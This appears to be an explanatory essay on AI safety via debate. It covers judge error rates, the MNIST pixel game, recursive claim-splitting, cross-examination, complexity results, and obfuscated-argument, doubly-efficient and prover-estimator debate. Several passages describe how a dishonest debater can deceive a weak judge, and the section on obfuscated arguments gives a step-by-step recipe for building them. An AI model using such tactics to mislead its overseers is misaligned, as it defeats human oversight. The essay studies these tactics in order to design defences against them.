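The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, who disagreed about many items, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings that most people didn't share. Still, a supervisor who treated the nine votes as independent would have been far too confident in them.

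Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote of randomly chosen people as one remedy for belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion already seems right. Voting helps against this bias only to the extent that people hold different beliefs. Similarly, repeating a question can average out a judge's random slips but not a consistent misconception, as UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* points out. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

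The institute's post proposes letting Bob overrule the judge on a small fraction of possible questions of his choice. In theory, Alice can then win only with an argument that would hold up under any set of judging errors of that size. It is hard to know what fraction to allow, because debaters may steer the judge towards strange questions, where errors are much more common than on everyday ones. A commenter on the post also worried that all the judgements relevant to one dispute might fit inside the allowed fraction, letting Bob defeat any argument.

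### Doing without the critic

Random checks perform badly in the model above, but unlike a critic's pointer, they don't require trusting anyone to find the error. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* calculates how many random checks a person would need. Its main example is a conference organiser reviewing a timetable that an AI system claims has no conflicts. The claim breaks into *J* separate requirements, for example that a given speaker's two sessions don't overlap. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random and compares the timetable with the original records.

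Two limits describe each round. If the organiser makes no mistakes, the probability that a false claim passes is at most *q*, which is 1 − 1/*J* for a random draw. The organiser carries out the check correctly with probability at least *c*. In the worst case, every botched check lets a false claim through, so the probability of a pass is at most

1 − c(1 − q)

The organiser rejects the claim if any check fails. After each passed check, the organiser multiplies the limits for the rounds so far and accepts the claim once the product falls to a chosen level, such as 5%. The probability of accepting a false claim is then at most that level, whatever the AI system outputs.

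The organiser needs many checks because each pass is weak evidence. With 100 requirements and *c* = 0.9, a pass may be only 0.9% less likely for a false claim than for a true one, so the organiser needs more than 300 passes. Each round also gives a true claim another chance to fail because the organiser slips. If the AI system always supplies the right records, the guaranteed probability of accepting a sound timetable is *c* raised to the power of the number of rounds, which is practically zero here. Even if the organiser slipped just once in a thousand checks, that probability would be only about 74%.

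An opponent could shorten the review to one comparison. In the paper's example, a speaker, Lee, gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel that starts at 10:15. Anyone told to look at Lee's sessions can see the conflict at once. But how much a judge can infer from an opponent's silence depends on how good the opponent is at finding errors, whereas the 5% guarantee from random checks doesn't depend on anyone's skill at this.

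For some tasks, a reviewer can catch errors with random checks alone, without an opponent to point them out. To test whether two matrices (tables of numbers) multiply to give a third, the reviewer can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. If the product is wrong anywhere, the results differ at least half the time. The paper calculates that a reviewer who runs five such tests would accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. A reviewer who spent the same total effort multiplying the matrices in full could accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time, because one long calculation leaves more room for mistakes. These figures assume rates of human error that nobody has yet measured for this kind of review.

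### The pixel game

The 2018 debate paper included the first experiment in which an opponent's choice of evidence helped a weak judge. Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. They trained it on random pixels from the non-black parts of the image, where the pen had left a mark. Choosing among ten digits, it was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% with four.

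In the debate, two players saw the whole image. Each committed to a different digit, one of which was correct, and they took turns revealing non-black pixels until the judge had seen six (or four, in the harder version). The players could choose which pixels to reveal but could not fake them. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits its network scored higher.

The players were search programs, not trained models. Before each move, a player simulated 10,000 continuations of the game and used the actual judge to score the endings. To find the best lie for each image, the researchers had the liar argue for each of the nine wrong digits in separate games, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine succeeded. They averaged three runs of each game because taking the best of nine noisy results would have overstated the liar's success.

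The table shows how often the honest player won. In the last column, the liar did not have to commit to a digit and won if the judge's top choice among all ten digits was wrong.

| Pixels | First to move | Liar commits to a digit | Liar does not commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Honest player | 87.4% | 67.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 90.4% | 81.5% |
| 6 | Average | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | Honest player | 83.8% | 51.0% |
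| 4 | Liar | 86.7% | 68.4% |
| 4 | Average | 85.2% | 59.7% |

The headline result was a rise in accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels. Part of this rise comes from an easier question, since the judge chose among ten digits for the lower figure but between two for the higher one. The last column gives a fairer comparison because the judge still chooses among all ten. There, debate raised accuracy by 15 points with six pixels (from 59.4% to 74.4%) and by 11.5 points with four (from 48.2% to 59.7%), even though an opponent trying to mislead the judge picked half the pixels.

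The researchers think this works because an image usually contains more convincing evidence for the true digit than for any other. In one game the image was a 5 and the liar claimed it was a 6. The liar revealed pixels along the bottom curve, which the two digits share. The honest player answered with pixels at the top right, where most 6s have no ink. Committing to a digit hurts the liar, who could otherwise switch to whichever wrong digit fits the revealed pixels. Moving second helps either player, because that player sees the opponent's pixels before choosing and also has the last move.

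The successful lies were mostly 8s and 9s. A 5 could pass for an 8, and a 4 for a 9, probably because players could reveal only non-black pixels. A 5 lacks a stroke that an 8 has, and the honest player could have proved it was missing by showing a black pixel where an 8 would have ink, but the rules didn't allow this. With six pixels, some lie beat the truth on 11.1% of the images, and a player trained only to win would have learned to lie about those.

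The game leaves out most of the difficulties of real debate. The revealed pixels were always genuine, so neither player could invent evidence. The players' advantage over the judge came from seeing more of the image, not from better reasoning. They also had unrestricted access to a fixed judge while they searched for moves, which debaters would not have with a human judge. The honest player knew the right answer from the start. The paper describes its results as preliminary.

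Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a version of debate in ordinary language. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is, while the judge sees only what they reveal. The players may say anything, true or false, but each can reveal only one real pixel per game. They played it informally at OpenAI and found that the honest player tended to win. One pixel is enough because the players rarely have to use it. If Alice lies about the colour of a spot, Bob can reveal that spot and win, so when Bob doesn't challenge the claim, the judge can take it as true.

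## Why does a lie lead to a point where the judge can catch it?

In the cat-and-dog game, a lie about one spot fails because the judge can look at that spot. Most false answers are too large to check with one look. Irving and colleagues' central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, therefore depends on some way of getting from a large false claim to a small one that the judge can check. In their method, a debater must split its claim into sub-claims, and the opponent chooses which one the debate follows.

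### A false sum

Eight cards lie face down: 3, 7, 4, 6, 5, 2, 8, 5. They sum to 40. Both debaters know the numbers, but the judge has time to turn over only one card. Alice says the sum is 41, and Bob objects.

The judge asks Alice for the sum of the first four cards and the sum of the last four. Her two figures must add up to 41, or the judge will see that she has contradicted herself. The true sums are both 20, so at least one of her figures is false. Bob picks a false one, and Alice has to split that group of four cards in the same way.

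| Round | Claim in dispute | Alice's two parts | True values | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All eight cards sum to 41 | 20 and 21 | 20 and 20 | The last four cards |
| 2 | The last four sum to 21 | 7 and 14 | 7 and 13 | The last two cards |
| 3 | The last two sum to 14 | 8 and 6 | 8 and 5 | The eighth card |

The judge turns over the eighth card and finds a 5, so Bob wins.

Alice can't escape by putting the error somewhere else. Let *e* be her claimed sum minus the true sum, which here is 1. When she splits a claim, the errors in the two parts satisfy

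e = e₁ + e₂

so if *e* is not zero, *e*₁ and *e*₂ cannot both be zero. She could answer 30 and 11, with errors of 10 and −9, but then both parts are false and Bob can follow either. He has a false part to choose in every round, and after three rounds that part is a single card.

Doubling the number of cards adds only one round. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, twenty rounds are enough for a million cards. The judge does twenty additions and still turns over only one card. Without the debate, the judge would have to turn over all the cards and add them up.

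### A false objection

Suppose instead that Alice says 40 and Bob objects anyway. She gives the half-sums as 20 and 20. Both are correct, but Bob must dispute one of them. Whichever he chooses, Alice splits it correctly. After three rounds she names the number on a single card, and she is right whichever of the eight cards Bob has led the judge to.

When Alice claimed 41, she was still right about seven of the eight cards, and she would have won if Bob had led the judge to one of those. A judge who picked halves at random would have found the false card one time in eight, or about one time in a million with a million cards. Bob found it every time because he knew where it was. An honest critic needs only one path that ends in a refutation, and a false sum always has one, while a dishonest critic attacking a true sum has no such path to find.

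Irving and colleagues describe a debate as one path through a tree of all possible arguments and replies. That path can represent the whole tree if both sides choose their best moves. They compare a debate to a game of Go between two professionals. An amateur cannot judge the individual moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

### Splits that settle the claim

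The card game works because the two halves make up the whole. For other subjects, the debaters and the judge need a rule for getting from the sub-claims back to the claim. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) defines such a rule as one that gives the correct answer to the claim whenever the answers to the sub-claims are correct. In a proof, the rule might be that the conclusion holds if every step holds. In the paper's example from social science, a statistical assumption counts as justified if a majority of the published papers in the field are correct and support it. The rule may also disallow a split that is valid but too hard for a person to verify.

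Ordinary arguments often break this condition. A dishonest debater can make several true statements that together suggest something false, and an opponent who must attack one of them has no false statement to attack. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a remedy from their experiments at OpenAI. Each argument also includes the sub-claim that the statements in this round favour the debater's answer, and the opponent can dispute that sub-claim.

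Evidence that comes in degrees is harder to split. Irving and colleagues thought the method would work perfectly where considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but were unsure whether it would work in general. They suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. In an online discussion of their paper, a commenter objected that even an honest, well-calibrated Alice will be overconfident about roughly half her points, and Bob could spend all his effort on the worst of them.

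Debates also need a different way of scoring when debaters state probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whichever figure was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore replaced winning and losing with a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes. Under a logarithmic score, for example, the dishonest debater does slightly better in 98% of debates, but so much worse in the other 2% that the honest debater has the higher average.

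### Holding a debater to its words

Alice cannot change what "the last four cards" means halfway through the card game, but debaters using ordinary language often make this kind of change. In 2019 a team at OpenAI ran debates between people on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, with one person defending the right answer and another a wrong one. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup* that they wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Early debates had no fixed format, and they did not work reliably even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the discussion away from the weak part of their case.

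The team then made the debaters split each argument into two to four short claims. The opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with only one objection. Whoever won the last round won the debate. This format made another problem obvious, the ambiguity of short claims.

One puzzle asked about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. This argument relies on two meanings of "the iceberg". The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that need not make the water spill. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would make it spill, but that displacement doesn't increase. The debater could switch to whichever meaning protected the step under attack. The honest debater had 250 characters to explain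 this to someone who did not know the physics, and often failed.

The team responded with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent saved at the moment the opponent made the statement. The copy does not know which step will later be attacked, so it cannot choose the meaning that would best defend that step. If the copy's answers are consistent, the questioner attacks the step that is false under that meaning, and if they are inconsistent, the questioner shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, and the judge reads only the answers that a debater quotes.

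Barnes and colleagues give an example much like the card game. A debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight, and two rounds later has to defend the claim that two primes lie between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, this is true, but then the debater's counts add up to nine only if 5 is counted twice. Under cross-examination, a copy of the debater answers that "between" means above 5 and up to 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the claim is false.

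Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that a developer can copy a language model by running it again with the later messages removed from its context. For human debaters, Barnes and colleagues proposed teams of two, in which a partner who has seen only the early part of the debate answers the question, but they had not tested this. They also suspected that the game has no stable solution, because each debater has to agree with its own copies while staying unpredictable to an opponent that is a copy of the same model.

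### Finding the false part and checking it

Bob wins the card game only because he knows which half-sum is false. He can check by adding up the cards himself, but in other subjects the opponent may not be able to repeat the work. The online commenter on the 2018 paper described a debater who runs a large computation before the debate and then lies about its result. Irving and colleagues had suggested letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers inside the network as it works. They thought this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Debate would still fail if an argument had a flaw that neither debater could locate.

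The outcome also depends on the judge's last check. If the judge misreads one card in ten, the honest side loses one debate in ten, however well it argued. Splitting a question into smaller claims reduces errors caused by the question's size, but it doesn't help if the judge is wrong about the small claim at the end. The judge also needs genuine evidence to check. Irving and colleagues note that debating how a coin landed is useless if the coin stays hidden.

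Outside arithmetic, the last check may be a step of reasoning about things the judge has never heard of. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, which narrows to four statements from category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics:

- Any free functor from Set to Group is left adjoint to a forgetful functor.
- There is only one forgetful functor.
- A functor has only one left adjoint.
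- There is only one free functor from Set to Group.

Both debaters accept the first three statements, and Alice says the fourth is the proof's first error. A judge who knows none of the terms can still see that the fourth follows from the others. Alice cannot then reject one of the first three, because she committed at the start to where the first error was. The paper concedes that this will leave readers uneasy, since a debater might persuade the judge to accept a statement that only looks logical.

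### From sums to PSPACE

Halving also works on problems far harder than addition. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting the primes below a very large number. If the limit is 10¹⁰⁰, Alice states the number of primes in the whole range and in each half, Bob picks a half, and they repeat the process on that half. After at most 333 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime, which a computer can do quickly. Counting the primes directly would take about 10⁵⁰ steps with the fastest method that the paper cites.

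Debaters can settle a dispute about a long computation in the same way. Alice states what is in the computer's memory at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains an error. Narrowing a computation of 2ⁿ steps to a single step takes *n* rounds, and the judge then checks that step. The computation can be very long, but the contents of the memory must be short enough for Alice to write down.

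That restriction leads to the complexity class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, however long the computation takes. NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short witness, lies inside PSPACE, and researchers expect PSPACE to contain many more problems. One example is finding perfect play in a board game with a limited number of moves, because nobody knows of a short witness showing that a move is best against every reply.

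Irving and colleagues compare a judge with and without an opponent in the debate. A polynomial-time judge, one whose work grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, can settle NP problems by checking a witness from one debater. With two debaters who play optimally and a polynomial number of statements, such a judge can decide every problem in PSPACE. The proof uses a standard way of writing these problems. For each one there is a quick checking procedure *H* such that, for any question *q*,

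the answer to q is "yes" ⇔ ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Alice chooses *x*₀, Bob replies with *x*₁, Alice answers with *x*₂, and at the end the judge runs *H*. The formula is true exactly when Alice has a winning move at every turn, whatever Bob does. With no statements from the debaters, the judge can settle only problems in P. With one statement from Alice, the judge can settle problems in NP, and each further reply lets the judge settle a class of problems at least as large.

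In 1992, Shamir published a way to check answers to any problem in PSPACE with only one untrusted prover. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors explain why supervisors cannot simply use this method instead of debate. It needs an exact mathematical description of the computation being checked, so it fails when some steps consist of asking a person for a judgement. Two competing debaters can still reach the right answer in such cases, because the judge answers only the final question in dispute.

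The basic method is also limited when the contents of the memory are too long to show the judge, because the debaters can only describe them, and their descriptions become ambiguous. Barnes and colleagues proved that cross-examination overcomes this limit and extends debate to NEXP, a larger class of problems in which even the witness can be exponentially long. By answering questions about any part of the witness, the debater commits itself to the whole of it.

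Alice could also cheat when a computation has random steps, by choosing the "random" outcomes so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues solved this for some computations by having both debaters supply a random number between 0 and 1. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so the result is random if either number is truly random. This works well only when small errors in individual steps cannot add up to a large change in the answer.

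### How much the judge has to read

A polynomial amount of work can still be more than any person could do. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore ask how little of a debate the judge can read and still decide correctly. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) that the judge must inspect across the input and the transcript, under the best possible rules. The honest side must be able to win every time, and the transcript can be any length.

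Their main technique drops the repeated halving. Take a calculation that runs through a circuit of *m* gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob writes down the location of one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the location, which takes log₂ *m* bits, and then reads Alice's value for that gate and for its two inputs:

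bits read ≤ log₂ m + 3

For a circuit of about a million gates, that is 23 bits. In the card game, Alice would write out all the partial sums at once, and Bob would name the first bad addition or the false card. Alice writes much more than before, but the judge reads very little of it.

If a judge reads *k* bits one at a time and uses each to decide where to look next, there are fewer than 2ᵏ places it could look. So if the answer can depend on any of *n* input bits, the judge needs to read at least about log₂ *n* of them. Letting the judge choose places at random lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

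The same technique works on the judge's own reasoning. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out every step the judge would take to reach a verdict, and Bob points to one that is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that a judge can decide essentially every problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n*. (The exact class, PSPACE/poly, also allows the judge some fixed advice for each input length.)

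For example, the paper says the judge needs around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however hard the problem is. That is close to the minimum for a problem that depends on every bit, and some problems may need more. If the judge's reasoning took a circuit of *n*² gates, the formula would give 43, which is still tiny compared with a million. But these figures are numbers of bits read, and a person deciding whether a sentence is misleading may need far longer for one query than a computer needs to check a gate.

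### What optimal play assumes

These results apply to debaters that have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible move. In the prime-counting debate, Alice must know the exact number of primes below 10¹⁰⁰, and Bob must know which of her figures is false. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors observed in 2023 that the original framework relies on an honest debater who can simulate an exponential number of steps, which no real system can do.

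Saying that debate "decides" a problem means that the verdict would be right if both debaters played perfectly. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) explains that this does not mean the judge could verify the answer. A commenter there argued that if physical machines cannot play optimally, proofs about optimal play do not show that any system we build is safe. Another replied that the optimum is still worth knowing about. For example, this commenter had more confidence in a learning algorithm because of proofs that it would succeed with unlimited data and computation.

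*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) also criticises the assumption that the two models are equally able and one of them is truthful. Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, but argued that debate can work even when neither is, as long as honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time. But early in training both models may be dishonest, and a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives them no reason to lie a little less.

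Barnes and Christiano hoped that trained models would find compact ways to represent very large problems, and could then spell out only the disputed part for the judge. They never expected real debaters to have unlimited computing power.

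## What if the honest debater cannot find the false step?

Bob wins the card game because he always knows which half-sum is false. Irving and colleagues gave the honest side the same advantage in their general result by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. A real debater may know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step towards it is wrong. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often exploit this. They called the problem obfuscated arguments and had no fix for it. Both debaters know that an obfuscated argument contains a flaw, but neither can find it with feasible effort.

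### What happened in the physics debates

The team had already changed the rules to stop debaters from dodging questions or switching between meanings, but dishonest debaters could still win with long arguments. As far as the team could tell, someone could build an obfuscated argument for a wrong answer to every physics puzzle they were using. They published three examples, about the iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early forks in these arguments, it was unclear which branch contained the mistake, and the team saw no easy way to find it except to look at every claim.

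Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and that has about a 50% chance of being true anyway. It should sound like something an honest debater would say and give real support to the wrong answer. The debater asserts it, argues from it, and then defends it with more sub-claims chosen the same way. After many repetitions, the debater has usually assumed enough falsehoods to support a false conclusion, but doesn't know which sub-claims are false.

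A version in pure logic shows why the flaw is so hard to find. Alice defends a statement F that both debaters know is false. She picks another statement, A, which neither of them can settle and which is as likely to be true as false. She then claims "A" and "if A, then F", which together give F. One of the two claims must be false, but nobody can say which without knowing whether A is true. Alice then uses two more unsettled statements, B and C, to split each claim again. The table shows which of the resulting four claims is false. (In logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false.)

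| The facts, unknown to both debaters | The one false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | If B, then A |
| A is false, B is false | If "B implies A", then A |
| A is true, C is true | If C, then "A implies F" |
| A is true, C is false | If "C implies that A implies F", then "A implies F" |

Each claim is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, of which 1,023 are true.

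### Why a cheap check stops helping

The judge in the earlier model had time to check one step of an argument, with a hit rate *s* of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate *f* of 0.3. Let *h* be the probability that Bob names the wrong step when there is one. If he misses it, he names a sound step, and the judge rejects the false claim only by raising a false alarm. The judge's accuracy is then

½ + h(s − f)/2

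When Bob always finds the error (*h* = 1), the judge is right 75% of the time. When he finds it half the time, accuracy falls to 62.5%. When he has to guess among 99 steps, accuracy is 50.3%, the same as if the judge had picked a step at random. The judge can still check a step as easily and accurately as before. The methods that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2026 for cutting the judge's reading to a few bits don't help, because they also need Bob to locate the error.

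Bob can still truthfully say that one of the steps must be wrong, though he doesn't know which. But a dishonest Bob can say the same about a sound argument. The judge would have to reject every long argument if she accepted this objection, and accept every obfuscated one if she dismissed it. Checking a few steps rarely shows her whether an argument is sound, because almost all the steps in an obfuscated argument are correct too.

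Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from the same set of challenges as RSA-896. Quick tests can prove that such a number has smaller factors without finding them. Alice could divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains none. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to say which.

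They doubted that this trick would work on a judge. Bob could explain that finding a mistake in the proof behind the quick test is much easier than factoring, so if nobody finds one, the proof is probably sound, whereas failing to find a factor isn't good evidence that none exists. The judge can learn from a debater's failure to find a flaw, but only after learning how likely that debater was to find one. In the physics debates, debaters often judged this by a feeling, gained from solving many problems, that one approach was clean and another would get messy. A debater can't easily pass that feeling on to someone who has never studied physics.

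A judge also can't distrust every long argument that depends on all its steps, because honest arguments often have that structure. Barnes and Christiano drew two honest arguments as trees of claims. Each tree had more than 20 claims and was still largely unfinished. In one of them, the largest disagreement over any final claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. If an argument has 60 steps that must all hold, and each is independently 99% likely, the whole argument is only 55% likely. An expert may have a much shorter reason for believing the conclusion, but it may rest on concepts the judge lacks.

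The evidence for this is suggestive and fairly informal. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the published arguments, the reply was that the team hadn't tested this systematically, and that models might be better than people at building such arguments.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a supervisor can trust an argument if it is either small enough for the debaters to search completely or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. Later theoretical work developed both options.

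### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues took the first option in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate. Alice writes out all her work in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can always find an error by going through the steps in order and predicting how a person would judge each one.

If the work takes *T* steps, the honest debater can beat an opponent with unlimited computing power using a number of steps roughly proportional to *T* log *T*. In the simplest version, the number of human judgements stays the same however large *T* is. The method is "doubly efficient" because the rules limit the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

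People often disagree in their judgements, so in a more realistic version Alice states probabilities. In the paper's example, a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn should leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice might say that 75% of people would see such a flaw in a certain study. If Bob objects, the judge asks a group of raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

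The number of human judgements needed depends on how far small errors can spread. Let *K* be a number such that if every probability is off by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than *K*δ. The number of judgements grows with *K*², so the method saves effort only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*. Even with *K* = 1, the protocol as written needs about 20 million judgements of the disputed step to guarantee that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that percentage. The proof shows how the number of judgements grows, and a practical version would need far fewer.

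The method's main drawback is that someone has to write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up to the paper, explains why this may be impossible. During training, a model can learn a shortcut that solves a problem in a few steps, but only another model could judge those steps. A version that a person could judge might be as long as the model's entire training data.

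Expanding just the disputed part saves work only if Bob can tell which part to dispute. Suppose Alice's short version has 1,000 steps, and each would take another 1,000 to explain to a person. If Bob names one of those steps, Alice writes only 2,000 steps in total instead of a million. But Alice can choose steps that neither model knows how to judge. Bob then has the original problem of not knowing which step is false, so he has to ask her to expand all of them.

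The follow-up explores a way for Bob to show that Alice is bluffing. In the factoring example, she claims to know that no range contains a factor. Bob multiplies two secret primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice the same kind of question about the product. If the copy claims that a range contains no factor when one of Bob's primes is in it, he can prove it wrong. This works only for problems where someone can prepare a question together with its answer, and some cryptographic problems are designed to prevent that. A commenter pointed out that the copy could just say "I don't know". The reply conceded that Bob would have to show that his question was about as hard as the original, and that nobody knew how to define "about as hard" in a useful way.

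### Letting the opponent be uncertain

A later method lets Bob state his uncertainty instead of naming an error. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. She splits that sub-claim, and they repeat the process until they reach one that the judge can check.

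Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says just that. He gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true, and he gives the whole claim no chance, because he is certain that one part is false. If the judge now checks a sub-claim, Alice's reward for saying "too low" is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 when it is true and 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 when it is false. On average she gets

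0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Saying "too high" also gains her nothing on average. She can gain only if she knows more than Bob about where the error is. When neither debater can find the error, Alice therefore gains nothing on average, whereas in the original game Bob lost.

Bob could also be the liar. He might assign a low probability to a true claim and then accurate probabilities to all its parts. To prevent this, Alice earns a reward in each round for correctly predicting how Bob's probabilities for the parts conflict with his earlier probability for the whole. The rewards grow each round, so when an honest Alice catches Bob, she gains more than she has lost so far.

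This protection fails for arguments that depend on every step. Take a sound proof of 100 steps. A dishonest Bob says that exactly one step is wrong and gives each a 99% chance of being right. His figures are consistent, and each is off by only one percentage point, so Alice can win very little by exposing him. For the honest prover to win, her argument must be stable. A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

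each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε ⇒ the main answer is wrong with probability at most ρε

The proof has ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to certain failure. If ρ is small and Bob is badly wrong about the whole claim, he must also be noticeably wrong about some part of it.

If Alice has a stable argument and can answer all its sub-claims, she can average a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ over *d* rounds, whatever Bob does. If she sometimes answers wrongly, a suitable Bob can hold her average to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, even if her arguments are unstable. So an unstable argument can make an honest Alice lose, but it can't let her gain by lying. The reward for honesty is small, though, at 1/256 with ρ = 4 and three rounds, on a scale where the judge's final check is worth up to 1.

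The guarantee also covers only the average over many questions, so individual verdicts can be wrong. It assumes that Alice settles on a strategy first and that Bob then finds a good reply, which suggests updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but it builds him with a procedure that nobody could run, because each step needs the true answers. The limit on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims in a split, so the factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims.

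The 2025 version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Three of the six authors found and corrected the error, and the guarantees above come from the revised version of July 2026.

### Two thirds of the papers

In 2026, Li and colleagues published simpler rules with a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. They work through the example of the statistical assumption whose acceptance depends on a majority of the field's papers.

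Suppose the field has 600 papers and Alice says that 400 of them support the assumption. If there is no majority, at most 300 do, so she must be lying about at least 100. Bob doesn't need to know which ones. He picks one of her 400 papers at random, and the chance that she has lied about it is at least one quarter. Eleven independent draws would catch her more than 95% of the time.

Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 50 support the assumption. If just one of those 50 doesn't, she has no majority, but a random draw from them finds that paper only 2% of the time. Under the new rules, Bob can point out that her claim depends too heavily on single papers, and she loses at once. The table shows how the chance of catching her changes with the size of the majority she claims.

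| Papers said to support, of 99 | Fewest lies if there is no majority | Chance that one draw finds a lie | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 90 | 41 | 46% | 2.2 |

The last column, ρ, is the fractional block sensitivity of Alice's claim, which is the same quantity as the stability number in prover-estimator debate. A block is any set of sub-claims whose answers, if all reversed, would change the conclusion. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, and ρ is the smallest total weight for which the weights in every block add up to at least 1. In the field of 600 papers, every block contains at least 100 of the 400 supporting papers, so Bob can give each supporting paper a weight of 1/100, for a total of 4.

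Bob then draws a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her lies would reverse it, so her lies form a block, and their weights add up to at least 1. Therefore

P(Bob draws a lie) = (weight of the lies) / (total weight) ≥ 1/ρ

The full debate repeats this at each level. Alice splits the current claim and answers each part, and her answers must support what she said before. Bob calculates ρ, and Alice loses if ρ is above a limit fixed in advance. Otherwise he draws one part at random, and Alice splits that part next. After *d* levels, the judge checks the remaining claim. Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of following a lie at each level, so a false claim fails the final check with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. The number of debates needed to catch a false claim reliably therefore grows with ρᵈ.

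With ρ = 4 and three levels, one debate catches a false claim at least 1 time in 64, and 191 debates catch it 95% of the time. If each claim had 99 parts, a complete search would cover 99³ = 970,299 final claims. But the number of debates needed rises quickly with depth, and ten levels would take over a million. Splitting a claim into two halves that must both hold gives a ρ of only 2. If one card in a million is false, twenty rounds of halving reach it with a chance of one in a million, the same chance the judge had without Bob.

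Honesty is a dominant strategy under these rules, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other debater does. An honest Alice with a stable argument wins every time. An honest Bob has his chance of catching a lie on every question, not just on average, and he doesn't have to adapt to Alice's strategy. In principle, this makes the debaters easier to train than in prover-estimator debate.

However, the guarantee assumes the judge's answers are correct, and repeating the debate gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true final claims at random, an honest Alice would get through all 191 debates only about 15% of the time. A supervisor could count her failures instead of rejecting her after the first, but distinguishing a failure rate of about 1% from one of 2% or 3% takes many more debates.

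### Why better rules may not help

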